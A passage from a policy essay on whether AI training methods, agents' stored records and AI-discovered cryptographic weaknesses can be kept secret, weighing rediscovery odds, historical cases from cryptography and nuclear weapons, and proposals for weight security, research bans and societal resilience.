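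Staff also change jobs, and California, where many leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids them to take confidential information with them, but xAI's failed lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how hard that is to enforce. More importantly, trade-secret law protects the owner's interests and doesn't require the owner to keep a dangerous method from spreading. A company can sue someone who steals its secret, but it is also free to publish or sell the secret itself.

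Export law comes closer to such a duty, because it can treat telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The June order initially required a licence for Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the models, and the government took two weeks to exempt them for Mythos 5. A similar rule for methods would affect ordinary conversations in most research teams. Brundage's objection to security clearances applies here too.

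American export rules generally don't restrict published information. A law requiring secrecy about a method would have to specify when researchers may publish it and what happens if a university in another country discovers it too. If the law bound only the first company to discover the method, that company would bear the burden of secrecy while everyone else remained free to publish.

A narrower duty to follow set procedures looks more practical. A regulator could require each large developer to keep a confidential list of methods that mainly help with weapons or hacking, limit who can see them and record every access. An inspector could check the records without judging how important each method is. The EU code already works somewhat like this by having companies define their own security goals. But the company writes the list, so it can leave out a method if restricting it would be awkward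 commercially. A thief who obtained the list would also learn exactly what to look for.

### Drafting a duty to guard what agents remember

It can be unclear who owns experience stores, since many are on customers' computers, mixed with their code and documents. A law could make thousands of businesses guard their agents' notes as strictly as weapons designs, which would be absurd for an insurer or an online shop. It could instead make developers hold all the notes centrally, but then one break-in might expose everybody's. European privacy law would complicate a ban on moving such records, since it gives people the right to obtain a portable copy of some of their personal data.

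Size and computing power don't help regulators decide which stores of agents' notes to cover. The robot notes that helped GPT-6-Astra so much took up no more space than a shopping agent's notes might. A rule would have to depend on what the agent was doing, and could be limited to work such as searching for software flaws or planning biological experiments.

Developers could use access agreements to protect an agent's records without a new law. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to organisations it has invited, through a programme for securing critical software. It could require them to protect the agent's records as strictly as Anthropic protects the weights, and to delete those records when the project ends. Each organisation would accept these terms in return for access to the model. But once an open-weight model can do the same work, anyone can build up similar records without signing an agreement.

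## Whether ideas can be kept secret, and what control is left if they cannot

A legal duty to guard methods would be justified only if methods can stay secret long enough to matter. Cryptographers have both failed and succeeded at this. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same ideas by 1977. IBM kept its secret for longer. Its engineers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept quiet after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Academics did not publish the technique until about 1990.

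Both organisations kept their secrets well. The difference was how soon somebody else had the same idea.

### How soon somebody else finds it

Suppose k rivals work independently and each would need an average of τ years to find a method. If each is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that none of them has it after t years is

P(still exclusive) = e^(−kt/τ)

Better security doesn't change how soon rivals succeed on their own. With two rivals who would each need five years on average, the inventor has a 67% chance of still being alone after a year. With ten such rivals, the chance is 14%, and the first succeeds after six months on average.

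But a rival that rediscovers the method may also keep it secret. Criminal groups would then be no closer to having it, so rediscovery by one large company undermines non-proliferation much less than publication does.

Rivals also search faster once they know that something works. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but it announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. Brundage points to a graph in DeepSeek's R1 paper, published a few months later, that shows a similar approach. DeepSeek may already have been working on it, so the effect of OpenAI's announcement is hard to judge, but the announcement must have made the idea look like a better use of scarce chips. A company can avoid giving such hints only by keeping quiet about its best results, which is difficult when it wants to sell the models that achieved them.

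Employees who leave also take ideas with them. If only 20 people know a method and each has a 10% chance of changing employers in a given year, the chance that all of them stay is 0.9^20, or 12%. Compartmentalisation limits how many people know the method, but those who leave still remember it. A researcher who moves to another leading developer may only give it something it would soon have found anyway, but one who joins a company that publishes its work could do far more damage.

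### Two refutations in one week

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and asks whether any setting of the variables satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2^n settings to try. The conjecture was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

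2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can work.

OpenAI announced its proof on October 26. By October 28, Anthropic had released its own, and two academics had posted simpler versions. Anthropic says its model discovered the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) also describes the two results as independent.

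Keeping its proof secret would therefore have given OpenAI only a very short lead. The conjecture had been open for 27 years and was then settled twice in a month, probably because two companies' models had become good enough at about the same time. The formula above doesn't account for better AI tools shortening τ for every rival that has them. Several groups may therefore invent the same method within weeks, even if it looks years ahead of its time.

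But the analogy with training methods is loose. Everybody in the field knew this conjecture, so each company knew what to ask its models, whereas the inventor of a training method needn't tell anyone what problem it solves. A computer can also check a proof with little computation, but a rival may have to pay for a very large run to learn whether a training method works at scale. Both discoverers were among the richest AI companies in the world, so their success isn't evidence that a group with a few chips could have done the same.

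The result also gave nobody a usable capability. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The episode is therefore evidence about how fast an idea reappears, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm a leaked idea can do.

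### Unix, encryption and copied music

Some people think trying to secure model weights is futile. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett responds to RAND's 2024 report by comparing weights with three things that owners or governments failed to control: Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

Only the Unix case gets a full argument. AT&T owned Unix, and universities needed its source code for research, so the company supplied it under severe legal restrictions that people largely ignored. Copies circulated privately for about 20 years. By around 1995, Linux had become a credible free replacement, and the secret code lost most of its commercial value. Muffett thinks the same thing is happening to weights, but faster. Hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers less than two years after the first leak of a major company's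 model.

This argument is good for business but weak for non-proliferation. Unix lost to Linux, an equivalent whose programmers wrote their own code, much as a closed model loses its exclusivity to an open-weight one. That took two decades, and a delay that long would be a great success for anyone trying to keep a weapon from spreading. Muffett's advice to give technology away and innovate faster than everyone else may well help a company or a country compete, but it doesn't address what happens if the technology helps people make a virus.

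Copied music resembles weights more closely, because each copy is complete and costs nothing to make. But record companies had to sell the file to millions of people, while a developer can sell a model's answers and keep the file. Cryptography is the better comparison for methods, because an encryption method is short and runs on any computer. The US government tried in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, and failed. A training method might be just as hard to contain, although for now anyone who gets it still needs a great many chips to use it.

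### What written instructions leave out

One argument that ideas can be kept secret is that a thief may need more than a stolen document to use them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists, interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. The designers used it to judge, for example, how far to trust a computer simulation of a new weapon, and they learned it by working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that written designs aren't enough, and that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, their country would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

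Early atomic bomb programmes fit this. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but didn't test its copy until 1949. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, started its own programme in 1947 and didn't test a bomb until 1952.

Tacit knowledge can't explain all of that delay, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that tacit knowledge matters less than the delay implies. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no access to secret material to design a bomb, and within about three years they had a credible design. But they never had to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill is in building it.

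Training a frontier model takes comparable experience. Engineers learn to recognise when a run on 100,000 chips is going wrong, or when a promising small result won't hold up at scale. A thief with only the recipe would probably waste some expensive runs before getting it to work. Tacit knowledge therefore makes stolen documents less useful, but it also gives employers more reason to hire the people who wrote them, which they can do legally.

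Secrecy that delays the spread of a capability by even a few months is useful if defenders use the time to prepare. They can do this for hacking, where open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Secrecy is much less useful if defenders don't know what to prepare for, or if the repair takes ten years.

### Whether AI can supply the missing experience

Capable AI assistants probably weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier, and do so more in AI research than in bomb-making, because almost all AI research happens on computers. An assistant can read error logs, fill gaps in a recipe and try dozens of small variations. In the TasteVal comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 already used computing power for experiments more efficiently than the best human experts.

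Baig and colleagues found that models are worse at judging which projects are worth the effort. But a stolen recipe already contains much of that judgement.

An assistant may still lack experience of very large training runs, because developers publish few of their logs and failures. If a leading developer trained its own model on internal records, the weights could hold some of that experience as well as the methods.

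### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography became a test of these arguments in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk.

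It published more on November 30. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers on lattice-based encryption, the basis of some new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper gave new methods for a quantum attack, which poses no immediate threat, and the other three supported the security of such systems. Rumours had circulated for two weeks before that, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used system. People can evidently hear that a secret discovery exists before they learn what it is, though the rumours may mislead them.

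By contrast, the companies restricted access to another set of findings. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

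Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, doubts that anyone can contain such discoveries. She warns against assuming that mathematics will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts careful disclosure when people need time to repair systems they are using, but objects to slowing the research itself. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products and may benefit from more work on cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

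The companies cite Goldwasser with approval, so they are closer to this position than their secrecy suggests. The sharper disagreement is over the NSA's plans. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive work and seeing any significant result first. The sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had practically stopped its cryptography research in November.

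The facts so far support Goldwasser's view of containment. At least two companies found weaknesses independently, each using models it had developed itself. A third company with an equally good model could probably find them too. A source in the Reuters story cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the findings might stay exclusive for only a few months, or somewhat longer if the search also needs unusual amounts of computing.

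When a model makes the discovery, keeping the idea secret can't replace securing the weights, because someone who stole them could ask the model to search again. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree, since they tightened security around their most capable models at the same time as they restricted the findings.

The government's December 2 warning revealed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that its new post-quantum standards don't share them, which is enough for a competent rival team to infer roughly where to look. But without the warning, defenders would have had no reason to hurry. After it, Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A few months of secrecy about the attack are therefore useful here,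 at least for organisations that can move quickly.

The pause in research is harder to defend. One source told Reuters that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and compared this with China's 90-day lag. The comparison exaggerates the setback, since Anthropic stopped only one line of research and kept developing its models. Still, defenders learn less about which systems are weak while the research is paused. Foreign companies can continue it, which is why the security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said that clearances could even bar non-American cryptographers from seeing their own work.

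### Guarding assets, limiting research or preparing for harm

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something close to traditional arms control to stop terrorists and other rogue groups. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. Developers would guard both weights and sensitive research, and build safeguards against misuse into their models. For rival states, the plan relies on deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI.

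This plan works poorly for know-how, because people can share know-how and still have it. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a terrorist group with a leaked method but no chips gains little, so non-proliferation can still work after ideas leak, as long as chips and weights stay under control. That is right at today's training costs, but it would be wrong if about ten chips were enough, as Byrnes guesses. Deterrence would suffer too, because states can't sabotage a project they can't find. The plan also does nothing about capable weights that companies publish, unless governments persuade them to stop.

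MIRI concludes that if dangerous ideas cannot be kept secret, people should not search for them. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. Owners of clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better methods, because these allow more capable models to be trained within a fixed computing limit. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after two years a run at the limit can achieve what used to take eight times as much computing. If it halves every three months, the factor is 256.

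The logic is sound, but enforcement would be extremely difficult. Inspectors can count chips but can't see what a mathematician writes in a notebook, and the restrictions would stop much useful research along with the dangerous part. MIRI's best answer is that many methods can't be evaluated without large experiments, which inspectors could notice. A ban would also discourage most scientists, even if it couldn't stop a determined few. But Byrnes's ten H100s fall below the 16-chip limit, so the treaty might miss the project it most needs to catch.

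The cryptography pause is a small trial of this approach under favourable conditions, as it involved only a few companies, one government and a narrow subject. Even so, VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, although the sources in the Reuters story said all three had paused. A treaty would have to establish compliance much more clearly, across many countries whose governments distrust one another.

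Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan assume that capabilities will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure. They favoured resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

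Unlike the other two policies, resilience protects against attackers regardless of how they obtained their models. A patched browser resists an attacker who stole a model, one who trained a model with a leaked method, and one who downloaded an equivalent model for free. Governments therefore don't have to predict which asset will matter most or which company will lose it.

But putting new defences in place takes time, and secrecy is one way to gain some. The organisations now replacing their encryption would be in much more trouble if the companies had published the attack in October. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach therefore works better alongside strong weight security than as a substitute for it. Some harm also can't be undone. Martin notes that officials worry about encrypted data that an adversary collects today and decrypts a decade from now, and new encryption won't protect data that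 has already been copied.
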